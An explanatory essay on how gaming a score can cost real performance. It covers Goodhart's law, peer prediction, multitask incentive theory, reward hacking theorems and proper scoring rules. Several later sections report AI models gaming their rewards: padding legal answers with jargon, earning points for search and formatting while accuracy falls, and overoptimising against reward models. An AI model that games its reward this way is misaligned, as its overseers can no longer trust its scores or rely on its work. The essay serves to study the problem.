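# When Gaming a Score Costs Real Performance

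## What does it mean for gaming a score to cost real performance?

Schools mark essays, journals rate reviews, and companies that train AI systems score each answer a system produces. In each case, the evaluator cares about something that is hard to observe directly and uses a number, the *score*, in its place. The party being evaluated wants to raise the score. *Task performance* is how well the work serves the purpose that the score stands in for. The two usually rise and fall together, which is why the score is useful. *Gaming* is changing a report or behaviour to raise the score rather than to do the task better. Economists, statisticians and computer scientists have asked whether a scoring scheme can make gaming self-defeating, so that distorting the work lowers the score as well as the quality of the work.

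A teacher who marks essays by length gives a higher mark to a student who makes every point twice, though the essay is no better and probably more tiresome. Few teachers would admit to marking this way, but marks can still follow length closely. *Close in Order, Off in Scale* (Rangel and Davalos, 2026) studied 1,000 essays by American pupils that human raters had marked from 1 to 6. The average mark rose from 1.88 in the shortest fifth of the essays to 4.07 in the longest fifth. Once the researchers had used 100 marked essays to set the scale, length alone predicted the human marks better than any of the 18 open-weight language models (models that anyone can download) they tested. When the SAT, an American college admission test, added an essay in 2005, a writing teacher reported in the Los Angeles Times' *New SAT* that the length of a sample essay was enough to guess its score, "even from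 across a room". None of this proves that padding works, since good writers tend to have more to say, but it gives a student who notices the pattern a reason to pad.

The AI counterpart is a summary rated by a *model judge*, a language model asked to assess the quality of a text directly. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four language models summarise 200 science articles from the Guardian and four model judges choose between the summaries in pairs. The longer summary won about 74% of the pairs that the judges decided, although winners were on average only 13 or 14 words longer than losers. When the researchers held every summary to roughly a tenth of its article's length, the longer one won 57%. The summaries weren't written to win, so the experiment shows how a judge might be gamed but isn't an example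 of gaming. Padding may also work less widely than this result suggests, because its effect depends on the kind of padding and on the scorer. In *Measuring What Matters -- or What's Convenient?* (2026), an automated scorer built on a language model gave slightly *lower* scores to answers that had simply been duplicated, by about a quarter of a standard deviation.

Honest effort can change the same surface features as gaming. A student who lengthens an essay by adding a good argument has not gamed the score, even if filler would have raised the word count just as much. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (2019) distinguishes the two by their causal effects. A response to the score is improvement if it raises the outcome the evaluator cares about, and gaming if it changes only the prediction of that outcome.

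The general worry is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who was writing about British monetary policy in 1975. As restated in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023), the law is that a pattern found in past data "will tend to collapse" when someone starts using it to control what people do. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen. Selecting for a high score also selects for lucky errors in the score (regressional); extreme scores may come from conditions in which the old relationship never held (extremal); the evaluator's own intervention may break the link between score and goal (causal); and other people with their own goals may exploit the score (adversarial). The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) applies the same idea to AI training and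 defines the "proxy gap" as the true objective minus the reward that developers compute. Goodhart's law warns that scores lose their meaning under pressure, but it doesn't establish whether the work itself gets worse or whether the person applying the pressure is worse off.

### Three questions to ask of a manipulation

Those open points become tractable once one looks at a particular manipulation and asks:

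1. Does it raise the expected score, that is, the average over whatever chance enters the evaluation?
2. Does it lower task performance?
3. How much effort does it take?

The answers can differ from one manipulation to the next, so it makes little sense to describe a score as safe or unsafe without a stated class of manipulations, a list of the things the gamer might do. Write $S(h)$ and $P(h)$ for the expected score and the task performance of honest work, and $S(m)$ and $P(m)$ for the same quantities after a manipulation $m$. Then, relative to a class:

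- a score is *gaming-proof* if $S(m) \le S(h)$ for every $m$ in the class;
- it is *tied to performance* if $S(m) < S(h)$ for every $m$ in the class with $P(m) < P(h)$;
- it is *cheap to game* if some low-effort $m$ in the class gives $S(m) > S(h)$ while $P(m) \le P(h)$.

A score can be gaming-proof without being tied to performance. If everybody gets the same mark, nothing students do can raise it, but bad work doesn't lower it either. A score can also be tied to performance without being gaming-proof. Suppose a teacher marks precisely on quality but adds a point for a compliment in the margin, and students can either drop an argument or write a compliment, but not both. Dropping the argument lowers both the quality and the mark, so the score is tied to performance for this class of changes, but the compliment still earns a point without improving the work. If students can do both at once,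 they can combine a compliment with a trivial omission, which raises the mark and lowers the quality. The score is then no longer tied to performance, even though the teacher marks the same way, because the class of changes has grown.

How much depends on the class is the subject of a theorem by Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They study reinforcement learning, in which an AI system learns a policy (a rule for choosing actions) from numerical rewards. A proxy reward and a true reward are "hackable" on a set of policies if the set contains two policies that they rank in opposite orders:

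$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi'),$$

where $J_1$ and $J_2$ are the expected totals under the two rewards. Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point to the owner. If the owner rewards only the attic, the pair is hackable: cleaning the attic alone earns more reward than cleaning the other two rooms, and the owner is worse off. If the owner rewards the attic and the bedroom, no such reversal exists. Even so, this second reward is not tied to performance in the sense above, because a robot that skips the kitchen does a third less of the job and loses no reward.

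Skalse and colleagues proved that two rewards are unhackable over the set of all policies, including those that pick actions at random, only if they rank every policy identically or one of them is constant. But for any finite set of policies that behave differently, there is an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward.

The question about effort matters because people game a score until further gaming is no longer worth the effort. In Hennessy and Goodhart's model, a formula predicts an outcome from observable features, and people choose how much to fake each feature. If the formula adds $\beta$ points per unit of a feature, and faking $a$ units takes effort worth $\tfrac{c}{2}a^2$ points, the best amount to fake is $a = \beta/c$. Say an examiner's formula gives half a mark per hundred words, and $c$ is a quarter. Each student then pads by 200 words and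 gains one mark, for effort worth half a mark.

Suppose the examiner expects this and takes one mark off everybody. The marks are accurate again, and Hennessy and Goodhart call such a prediction "manipulation-proof", but students still have a reason to pad. A student who stopped alone would lose a mark and save only half a mark's worth of effort, so they all keep padding, though none of them benefits. This is an *equilibrium*, a state in which nobody gains by changing strategy alone, even if the outcome is bad.

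### Who bears the loss

Someone who leans on the sink while standing on the bathroom scales gets a lower reading and fools nobody else. Lost performance is a real deterrent there, since the person wanted to know their weight. Most scoring is different. Let $\Delta S$ and $\Delta P$ be the changes in score and performance that a manipulation brings, $e$ its effort, $w$ the value of a point to the gamer, and $b$ the gamer's own stake in how well the task goes. Gaming is worthwhile when

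$$w\,\Delta S + b\,\Delta P - e > 0.$$

When $b = 0$, the middle term vanishes, so only the score and the effort can deter the gamer, however much damage the manipulation does.

Fabricated peer reviews are one example. In *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, Robertson and Koyejo (2025) had a language model write reviews of papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Some instructions asked for a faithful review, and others for one that misrepresented the paper's method. A model judge that did not see the paper scored the misrepresentations at 0.913 and the faithful reviews at 0.909. The difference is too small to suggest that fabrication raises the score, but fabrication clearly did not lower it. An editor who relied on a fabricated review would be misinformed, even though the review scored well. When the judge was shown the paper, it scored the faithful reviews higher,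 at 0.698 against 0.615 for the misrepresentations.

The same experiment also used a different kind of score, in which a language model judges whether two reviews seem to concern the same paper. Misrepresenting the paper's method lowered this score from 0.901 to 0.758, so a reviewer who cared only about the score would have had a reason not to do it. But reviews that misreported the paper's results still scored 0.893.

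Proving that gaming a score ruins the work will not deter people who never use the work. To be useful, a guarantee must ensure that gaming lowers the score too.

### Signals, reports and honesty

Most of the known guarantees concern reports. A *signal* is what a reporter privately observes or believes before reporting, such as a grader's impression of an essay or a forecaster's belief about tomorrow's rain. The report is what the reporter tells the evaluator, which may differ from the signal. A *garbling* is any transformation of the signal, possibly random, that uses no further information about the task. Examples include always answering "good", tossing a coin, and shading every opinion toward the middle. A *relabelling* is a garbling that swaps answers one for one, such as saying "good" for "bad" and the reverse. It loses no information, since anyone who knew the code could undo it. Copying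 details from someone else's review is not a garbling, because it adds information that the reporter's own signal did not contain.

A scheme is *truthful* if honest reporting gives the highest expected score when everybody else is honest, which makes universal honesty an equilibrium. It is *dominantly truthful* if honest reporting gives the highest expected score whatever the others do. (Usage varies, and *Measurement Integrity in Peer Prediction* (2021) warns that "truthful" takes on a wider range of meanings across the literature.)

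An example with two graders shows how the definitions differ. Both read the same essay, and each privately judges it good or bad with equal probability. Their judgments match 80% of the time. The evaluator cannot check who is right, so it gives each grader one point when their reports agree. This is a crude form of *peer prediction*, which scores a report by its statistical relation to other people's reports. If the other grader is honest, honesty earns 0.8 points on average, always saying "good" earns 0.5, and reporting the opposite of one's judgment earns 0.2, so the scheme is truthful. But if the other grader always says "good", honesty earns 0.5 and always saying "good" earns 1. The scheme is therefore not dominantly truthful, and the graders score higher if both ignore the essay (1 point each) than if both report honestly (0.8). More refined designs can share part of the problem. *Putting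 Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) shows that the standard two-answer mechanism has an equilibrium in which everyone always gives the same answer, as well as an honest one.

Dominant truthfulness closes that gap, but its basic definition also allows a flat payment, under which honesty is never worse than any other strategy because every strategy earns the same. *Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks* (2019) therefore adds the condition that a reporter who expects at least one informative peer to tell the truth must earn strictly more by honesty than by any strategy other than a relabelling. This still does not make honesty the best arrangement for the group as a whole, because reporters who cannot gain by changing strategy alone may still gain by changing together.

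### What "necessarily" means

The claim that distortion *necessarily* lowers a score is a theorem, so it is guaranteed only under the theorem's assumptions, including which manipulations are allowed. Robertson and Koyejo rely on the data processing inequality. Under this inequality, garbling one report cannot raise its *mutual information* with another, a measure of how much the two reveal about each other. As they point out, the inequality does not cover a writer who crams in as much detail from the source as possible, useful or not. That could increase the overlap with other reports while making the text worse to read.

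Another assumption is that the gamer cares only about the expected score. Guarantees for peer prediction, like those for *proper scoring rules* (scores for probability forecasts whose expected value is highest when forecasters report their true beliefs), usually concern that expected score. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) points out that this is enough only for people who value every additional point equally. Suppose a journal pays a bonus to reviewers who score at least 8. An honest review scores 6 for certain, and a distorted one scores 10 or 0 with equal chance, for an average of 5. Distortion lowers the expected score, as the theorem requires, but a reviewer who wants the bonus will still distort because an honest review can't earn it. The paper proposes a stronger condition, which requires honesty to give at least as good a chance as any other strategy of reaching every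 possible threshold. Honesty is then the best choice for anyone who prefers a higher score to a lower one, provided the other reporters are honest.

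## Why is it usually cheap to raise a score without doing better work?

A student has ten hours to prepare for a test. An hour of study adds 2 points to the student's score and 1 unit of skill. An hour spent on test tricks, such as memorising the examiners' favourite question formats, adds 3 points and no skill. A student who wants only points will spend all ten hours on tricks, gaining 30 points and no skill rather than the 20 points and 10 units of skill that studying would bring. If an hour of tricks added only 1 point, the same student would spend all ten hours studying.

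This calculation compares only points per hour and leaves out the value of the skill. Studying raises the score by building the skill, a step that tricks skip. Tricks don't always earn more points per hour, as the 1-point case shows. But a student who knows some tricks has every option an honest student has, plus the tricks, so their best achievable score is at least as high and often higher.

### How a score moves effort between tasks

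A score can also make work worse without any trickery, because people put less effort into whatever it leaves out. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) illustrates this with the dispute over paying American teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents expected them to give up on curiosity, creative thinking, writing and speaking in order to drill the basic skills that standardised exams cover. Such drilling is real teaching, not cheating, but the pay scheme gives teachers a reason to spend more time on it and less on the rest of the job.

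In Holmstrom and Milgrom's formal version, a builder remodelling a house divides attention between finishing on time, which the homeowner can measure, and things nobody can measure, such as courtesy and care over detail. The job is worthless to the homeowner if the unmeasured things get no attention. The builder will put in a certain amount of attention without any bonus, and minds only the total, so under a fixed price the builder will divide the hours as the homeowner wishes. Once there is any bonus for punctuality, each hour moved from care to speed earns the builder money and takes no extra effort, so the builder moves all of them. The best bonus is therefore zero, even if the builder is indifferent to risk.

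This result depends on strong assumptions, above all that an hour on one task is a perfect substitute for an hour on the other. When the tasks help each other, as when teaching basic skills makes it easier to teach reasoning, Holmstrom and Milgrom find that the measured task should carry a larger reward. They also suggest giving the two tasks to different people, so that a bonus for one can't draw time away from the other.

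The problem is not confined to tasks that go entirely unmeasured. Baker (1992), in *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement*, showed that pay based on anything other than the employer's own objective generally falls short of the ideal, and in later work he promoted the cosine of an angle as a gauge of the mismatch. Gibbons and Kaplan (2015), in *Formal Measures in Informal Management*, give a compact version. A worker chooses amounts $a_1$ and $a_2$ of two activities. Apart from noise, the worker's value to the firm is $f_1a_1 + f_2a_2$ and measured performance is $g_1a_1 + g_2a_2$. If the firm pays a bonus $b$ per unit of measured performance, the best rate is

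$$b^* = \frac{\lVert f \rVert}{\lVert g \rVert}\cos\theta,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the vectors $f$ and $g$.

The formula follows if doing activity $i$ at level $a_i$ costs the worker $\tfrac{1}{2}a_i^2$. The worker chooses $a_i = b\,g_i$, so the measure sets the ratio of the two activities and the bonus sets only their scale. Value minus effort cost is $b\,(f \cdot g) - \tfrac{1}{2}b^2\lVert g\rVert^2$, which peaks at $b^*$. At that peak, the firm and the worker together get a fraction $\cos^2\theta$ of what they could get if the firm paid for value directly.

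For study and tricks, $f = (1, 0)$ and $g = (2, 3)$, which gives a share of 31%. If tricks earn 1 point, the share is 80%. Doubling every mark changes neither figure, because it lengthens $g$ without changing its direction. The student in this version still does some tricks when they earn only 1 point, half as much as study, because the first few minutes of any activity take almost no effort. In the version with ten interchangeable hours, the student stopped doing tricks. Whether lowering the reward for tricks ends gaming or only reduces it therefore depends on how the effort required rises with time spent on each activity.

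Such distortions are hard to observe because people who game a measure tend to hide it. *A general test for distortions in performance measures* offers an indirect check by comparing estimates of how closely the measure tracks the organisation's true goal before and after the measure comes into use.

### When a different formula makes real work pay

If the teacher can see only the test, no grading formula will help the student who gets 3 points an hour from tricks. The teacher can curve the marks or attach prizes to them, but wherever a higher score is rewarded, tricks remain the quicker way to raise it. Adding a second measure can change this, even if it is just as easy to game.

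Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, imagine a class graded on a test and homework. Say an hour of study adds 2 points to each, an hour of cheating on the test adds 3 points to the test alone, and an hour of copying adds 3 points to the homework alone. Cheating raises each score more than study does, but if the two count equally, an hour of study adds 2 points to the average and an hour of either kind of cheating adds 1.5. If the test makes up a share $\lambda$ of the grade, study raises the grade more than either kind of cheating when $3\lambda < 2$ and $3(1-\lambda) < 2$, so when $\lambda$ is between a third and two thirds.

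To tell whether any formula can induce study, Kleinberg and Raghavan ask how little effort would match an hour of it on every measure at once. Let $v_{ki}$ be the points that an hour of activity $k$ adds to measure $i$, and $y_k$ the hours spent on that activity. The quantity they compute is

$$\kappa = \min_{y \ge 0} \sum_k y_k \quad\text{such that}\quad \sum_k v_{ki}\,y_k \ge v_{\text{study},\,i}\ \text{ for every } i.$$

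The least number of hours needed to match an hour of study, $\kappa$, can't exceed 1, because an hour of study matches itself. If $\kappa$ is below 1, the student can match study in less time and use the time saved to gain more points, so study can't be the best choice under any formula that rewards higher marks. In the example, replacing an hour of study takes 40 minutes each of cheating and copying, or 80 minutes in total, so $\kappa = 1$. If cheating and copying each added 5 points an hour, the replacement would take only 48 minutes, and no such formula could make study the best choice.

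Kleinberg and Raghavan also proved the converse, that whenever $\kappa = 1$, some weighted sum of the measures makes study a best response. So if no weights work, a more elaborate formula won't either. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) extends this work to pass-or-fail decisions and to people who don't fully know how the evaluator decides.

The guarantee depends on which activities are available. If a classmate sells both the homework and the exam answers, and an hour spent getting them adds 3 points to each measure, then forty minutes of this raises every measure as much as an hour of study, and the guarantee no longer holds. The evaluator therefore has to know what the gamer could do and how much each option would raise the measures. Kleinberg and Raghavan consider keeping the formula secret a poor alternative, because people infer the rules from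 the decisions they see, and secrecy favours insiders.

### Why nearly every imperfect reward is hackable

*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) applies the multitask theory to AI systems. In reinforcement learning, the list of activities becomes the set of all policies the system might follow. Skalse and colleagues proved that almost every imperfect proxy is hackable over that set.

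The reason is that expected reward is linear. Write $F^\pi(s,a)$ for the expected number of times that policy $\pi$ takes action $a$ in state $s$, with later visits counting for less. Then

$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\,F^{\pi}(s,a).$$

Each policy is thus a point whose coordinates are its visit counts, and each reward function has a constant slope over the space of these points. If two reward functions slope in different directions, some step increases one reward and decreases the other. The designer can take such a step if policies may act at random, because every probability can then be adjusted slightly in any direction.

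In the cleaning robot example from the previous section, rewarding only the attic and the bedroom was unhackable as long as the robot either cleaned a room or didn't. That changes if the robot can decide at random whether to clean a room. A robot that cleans only the attic earns 1 point and is worth 1 to the owner. A robot that always cleans the kitchen, and cleans the attic nine times in ten, earns 0.9 points on average and is worth 1.9. The first robot scores higher on the proxy, even though the second is worth more to the owner.

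Leaving out bad policies doesn't solve the problem. Skalse and colleagues proved that the same result holds for policies within any fixed margin of the best one, and for policies that are almost deterministic, because both sets still allow small changes to a policy.

An imperfect proxy can be unhackable over a finite list of policies, meaning that it never reverses the true reward's ranking of any two of them. The proof gradually changes the true reward into one that reverses some pair of policies. The pair must tie before it swaps places, and the reward at that point is a proxy that ties the two policies without reversing any ranking. The original theorem was too broad, and *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects it by requiring that the policies' visit counts do not all lie on one line. A list of two policies, for example, always fails this condition. A proxy that doesn't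 reverse their ranking must either match it or tie them, which leaves no ranking at all. A very short list can still be useful if the proxy ranks its policies correctly. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that a repaired proxy is unhackable when the list contains only the policy that training produced and a reference policy.

The general theorem shows that some change in policy would raise the proxy reward while lowering the true reward, but not that training will find it. Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is strict, since it counts reversals that would never arise in practice. For example, a robot learning to wash dishes is unlikely to find a policy that solves climate change but neglects the dishes. They also cite earlier experiments with hand-built proxies in which hacking occurred in five of nine settings. *Correlated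 Proxies* (2024) rejects the definition as too restrictive and argues that reward hacking should mean falling below a stated level of true reward.

### What happens as optimisation continues

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how much harm training does in practice. They studied reward models, which are networks that score a language model's answers. Because human judgments are expensive, they instead used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters to label pairs of answers. They trained smaller proxy reward models on these labels, optimised answers against a proxy, and tracked the gold score. They optimised with either reinforcement learning or best-of-$n$, which draws $n$ answers and keeps the one the proxy scores highest.

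They expressed the amount of optimisation as $d$, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the probabilities of the answers have moved from those of the original model. The gain in gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

Here $\alpha$ controls the early improvement and $\beta$ the later decline. Under best-of-$n$ the gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, and the improvement is gone at twice that distance. The researchers chose this formula from data up to $n = 1{,}000$ and tested it up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more data gave better gold scores. The common safeguard of penalizing movement away from the original model did no better than stopping early. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same kind of curve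 in methods that learn from comparisons without a separate reward model.

The decline depends on whether the proxy's errors favour particular behaviours, and random error does not by itself explain it. If the proxy equals the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, a higher proxy score still predicts a higher gold score. When the noise varies as much as the gold score does, each extra proxy point brings half a gold point on average, so the gold score rises more slowly but does not fall. Gao and colleagues inferred that the noise must have a different distribution or that another kind of Goodhart effect was at work. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a constant error does not affect ranking, since a proxy that is always 5 points too high still ranks every answer correctly.

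*MEND* (2026) applied one training method to image generation with two different rewards. Training on an automatic rating of beauty raised that rating from 5.2 to 9.7, while every other evaluator's score collapsed. By contrast, after 200 updates on PickScore, another automatic rating, the images scored better than the originals on the other ratings too, although their diversity fell by more than half.

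More data postpones the decline, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy they recorded the best gold score that best-of-$n$ could reach with up to 8,192 answers. This peak grew roughly as the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, $M$. In a simplified model, they proved that the gain cannot exceed

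$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}},$$

where $\sigma$ is the spread of gold scores, $K$ the permitted KL divergence and $p$ the share of possible answers that suit a given prompt. The data term arises because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers, and the best of many random draws lies only a little above the best of a few. Constants aside, raising the peak by about 41% means squaring the number of comparisons, say from 600 to 360,000. A plain logarithm fitted the measurements almost as well, so the slowness is better established than the exact formula.

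Training runs with other kinds of reward show the same divergence. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a model was trained against written marking criteria for medical questions. Its gold score reached 31.2% around step 240, then fell while its proxy score climbed to 72%. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a legal reasoning model's accuracy fell by 43 percentage points as its answers became longer and included more citations and legal jargon.

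*What Broke & Why* (2026) traces one such failure to a reward that added up separate points. A search agent could earn points for searching, citing and formatting whether or not its answer was right. Its reward was near 0.50 while its exact-match accuracy fell from 26.8% to 19.9%.

### What would make gaming expensive

In these models, gaming is easy when the gamer can produce everything the score depends on with less effort than good work takes. An evaluator can try to prevent this by adding measures that only real work improves together, limiting the available policies, or stopping training early. Each of these methods requires a fair idea of what the gamer might do.

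The alternative is to make the score depend on something the person being scored cannot produce. A weather forecaster can't change the weather, and a grader can't change a colleague's independent impression of an essay. If their own signal is their only information about that outside fact, garbling their report can only remove information. The scoring formula must then lower the score when information is lost, which paying two graders simply for agreeing did not reliably do.

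The theorem of Skalse and colleagues does not rule out such a score. The score has to rank honest work above every manipulation, but it may rank the manipulations in the wrong order among themselves. Suppose the robot's owner gives 1 point each for cleaning the attic and the bedroom and 3 for the kitchen. This reward is hackable because cleaning only the kitchen scores more than cleaning the other two rooms, though the owner values it less. But a robot that can clean all three rooms loses points for any room it skips, so it still scores highest by cleaning them all.

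If the kitchen takes as long as the other two rooms and there is no time for all three, the robot will clean the kitchen and the owner will be worse off. The protection holds only when honest work is feasible. A forecaster who already has a belief can report it as easily as any other number, but a reviewer who needs a day of reading to form an opinion may be more like the robot that is short of time.

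## Why does a dishonest forecast score worse under a proper scoring rule?

Suppose a weather forecaster believes there is a 70% chance of rain tomorrow but is tempted to announce 90%, because bold forecasts impress people. After tomorrow, an evaluator can score the announced probability against the outcome, using a formula called a *scoring rule*.

One simple scoring rule gives forecasters the probability they assigned to whatever happened. A forecast of a 90% chance of rain scores 0.9 points if it rains and 0.1 if it stays dry. This *linear score* rewards exaggeration. A forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 70% expects to score 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 points by saying 70%, 0.66 by saying 90%, and 0.70 by saying 100%.

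The *Brier score*, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, charges the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, counting rain as 1 and a dry day as 0. If the forecaster believes $p$ and reports $q$, the expected loss is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2.$$

If a forecaster believes the chance of rain is 70%, reporting 70% gives an expected loss of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, while reporting 90% gives 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25. The exaggeration cuts the loss from 0.09 to 0.01 when it rains but raises it from 0.49 to 0.81 when it stays dry, and that increase is large enough to outweigh the more frequent gains. Under the *logarithmic score*, the loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened, so a forecaster who called rain certain suffers an infinite loss on a dry day.

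| Report, when the belief is 0.7 | Linear score (higher is better) | Brier loss (lower is better) | Log loss (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.58 | 0.21 | 0.611 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.25 | 0.765 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | infinite |

A scoring rule is *proper* if no report has a better expected score than the forecaster's true belief, and *strictly proper* if every other report has a worse one. The expected score is calculated from the forecaster's own beliefs. The Brier and logarithmic rules are strictly proper. A rule that gives one point when the outcome the forecaster called more likely occurs is proper but not strictly so, because someone who believes 0.7 expects 0.7 points from any report above one half. Under a strictly proper rule, a forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 0.7 but reports 0.9 will still outscore an honest one if it rains on 90% of such days, but only by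 luck.

Improper rules can look sensible. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) discusses a criterion that statisticians use to choose between models, which adds the squared error of the predicted average to the predicted variance. The variance term penalizes vague forecasts, but a forecaster can avoid the penalty by claiming to be certain, which leaves the squared error unchanged. The best report is therefore always a single number with no uncertainty.

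### Proper rules and convex curves

Once the forecaster has reported $q$, only two scores are possible: $S(q,1)$ if it rains and $S(q,0)$ if it doesn't. The expected score is therefore a straight line in the belief $p$:

$$p\,S(q,1) + (1-p)\,S(q,0).$$

Each possible report has one such line. A forecaster with belief $p$ wants the report whose line is highest at $p$. Under a proper rule, that is the honest report, so the expected score from honesty, $G(p)$, equals the height of the highest line at every $p$. The maximum of a set of lines is always convex, meaning that its slope never decreases as $p$ increases.

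The argument also works in reverse. Take any smooth convex curve $G$ and let a report of $q$ select the tangent to the curve at $q$. The two scores are the heights of that tangent at $p = 1$ and $p = 0$:

$$S(q,1) = G(q) + (1-q)\,G'(q), \qquad S(q,0) = G(q) - q\,G'(q).$$

A tangent to a convex curve never rises above the curve, so no report can beat the honest one. Where the curve has a corner, any line that touches it there without crossing it can serve as the tangent. Each proper rule therefore corresponds to a convex curve and vice versa, and the rule is strictly proper when the curve has no straight stretches. As *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) recounts, McCarthy characterised the proper rules for finite sets of outcomes in 1956. Savage gave the representation its familiar form in 1971, and Gneiting and Raftery proved a rigorous version that also covers forecasts of quantities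 such as temperature, in a report that became a journal article in 2007.

The expected loss from misreporting is the gap between the curve and the tangent:

$$D(p,q) = G(p) - G(q) - G'(q)(p-q).$$

This gap is a *Bregman divergence*. For the Brier score, $G(p) = -p(1-p)$ and the gap is $(p-q)^2$. Here that is 0.2² = 0.04, the difference between 0.25 and 0.21. For the logarithmic score, the gap is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here is 0.7 ln(0.7/0.9) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.1), or about 0.154 nats (the unit of information for natural logarithms). Gao and colleagues used the same divergence to measure how far training had moved a language model.

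Under the Brier score, a dishonest report adds an expected penalty equal to the square of its distance from the forecaster's true belief, so small lies add very little. Reporting 72% instead of 70% adds 0.0004 points. Suppose looking bold is worth 0.1 points to the forecaster per unit of exaggeration. The best exaggeration $x$ then maximises $0.1x - x^2$, which gives $x = 0.05$ and a report of 75%. A strictly proper rule ensures that dishonesty lowers the expected score, but a forecaster with something else to gain may still benefit overall from a small lie.

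### Why the lost score is also lost performance

The organiser of an outdoor event can use a rain forecast to decide whether to hire a tent. The tent costs $c$, measured as a fraction of the damage that rain would do without one. Hiring it is worthwhile if the chance of rain exceeds $c$. Compared with perfect foresight, the organiser loses $1-c$ if it rains and there is no tent, and $c$ if there is a tent and it doesn't rain.

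When the forecaster believes 70% and announces 90%, an organiser whose tent costs 0.5 hires it either way and loses nothing by the lie. An organiser whose tent costs 0.8 would do better to go without, since the expected damage is only 0.7, but hires one on hearing 90% and so loses 0.1 on average. The lie harms only organisers whose costs lie between 0.7 and 0.9. If costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and every loss counts double, the total harm is

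$$\int_{0.7}^{0.9} 2\,(c - 0.7)\,dc = 0.04.$$

This is exactly the increase in the expected Brier loss, because the forecaster's whole Brier loss, $(1-q)^2$ on a wet day and $q^2$ on a dry one, is twice the average loss of these organisers. Schervish proved in 1989 that, under mild technical conditions, every proper rule for a yes-or-no event is a weighted total of such losses, apart from constants that the report cannot affect. As Gneiting and Raftery explain, the choice of rule sets the weights. Where the curve is smooth, an organiser with cost $c$ gets weight $G''(c)$, the curvature at that point. The Brier score weights all costs equally, while the logarithmic score uses $1/(c(1-c))$, which gives more weight to organisers with costs near 0 or 1. Awarding a point for the likelier outcome puts all the weight on a single organiser whose tent costs 0.5, which is why that rule doesn't penalise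 turning 70% into 90%. A rule is strictly proper when every interval of costs has some weight, so any dishonest forecast leads some organisers with positive weight to make the wrong decision.

A strictly proper rule is therefore both gaming-proof and tied to performance when the only manipulation is misreporting a belief the forecaster already holds. The link to performance assumes that people take the forecast at face value. A forecaster who always said 30% when they meant 70%, and 70% when they meant 30%, would do no harm to listeners who knew the code. The Brier rule would still worsen the forecaster's expected score by 0.16 points, because it compares the stated number with the actual weather.

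### Paying forecasters to find things out

A forecaster can also report honestly without doing any work. Suppose they start at 50%, and an hour reading the weather charts would move them to either 70% or 30%, with equal probability. This would lower their expected Brier loss from 0.25 to 0.21. If the hour is worth more than 0.04 points to them, they will skip the charts and truthfully report 50%. The reviewer who needs a day of reading to form an opinion has the same problem.

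The reward for research is the average of $G$ at the beliefs the research might produce, minus $G$ at the starting belief. Because $G$ is convex, this reward is never negative, but it may be small. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) extends the comparison to people who dislike risk by replacing average payments with the guaranteed payment each person would accept instead.

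Paying ten times as much per point makes the reward for research ten times as large and keeps the rule proper. If the payment must lie between 0 and 1, the reward depends on the shape of the rule. Under a Brier payment of $1 - (q - \text{outcome})^2$, the hour of research raises the expected payment by 0.04. Under a rule that pays 1 for calling the right outcome and 0 otherwise, it raises the expected payment by 0.2, from 0.5 to 0.7. The expected payment under this second rule forms a V when plotted against the belief, with its corner at 50%. *Optimization of Scoring Rules* (2020) finds that V-shaped rules are close to optimal when the forecaster's only choice is whether to make the effort.

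The corner, the belief at which both calls have the same expected reward, should normally be at the forecaster's starting belief. If the chance of rain is only 10%, a forecaster under the simple right-or-wrong rule can call "dry" without doing any research, because an hour of work that moves the belief to 20% or 0% won't change the call. Paying 1 for correctly calling rain and one ninth for correctly calling a dry day makes the two calls equally attractive at 10%, so even modest evidence is worth having. When the forecaster learns gradually, *Incentivizing Forecasters to Learn* (2023) shows that moving the corner away from the starting belief can keep them working for longer, although it weakens the incentive to begin.

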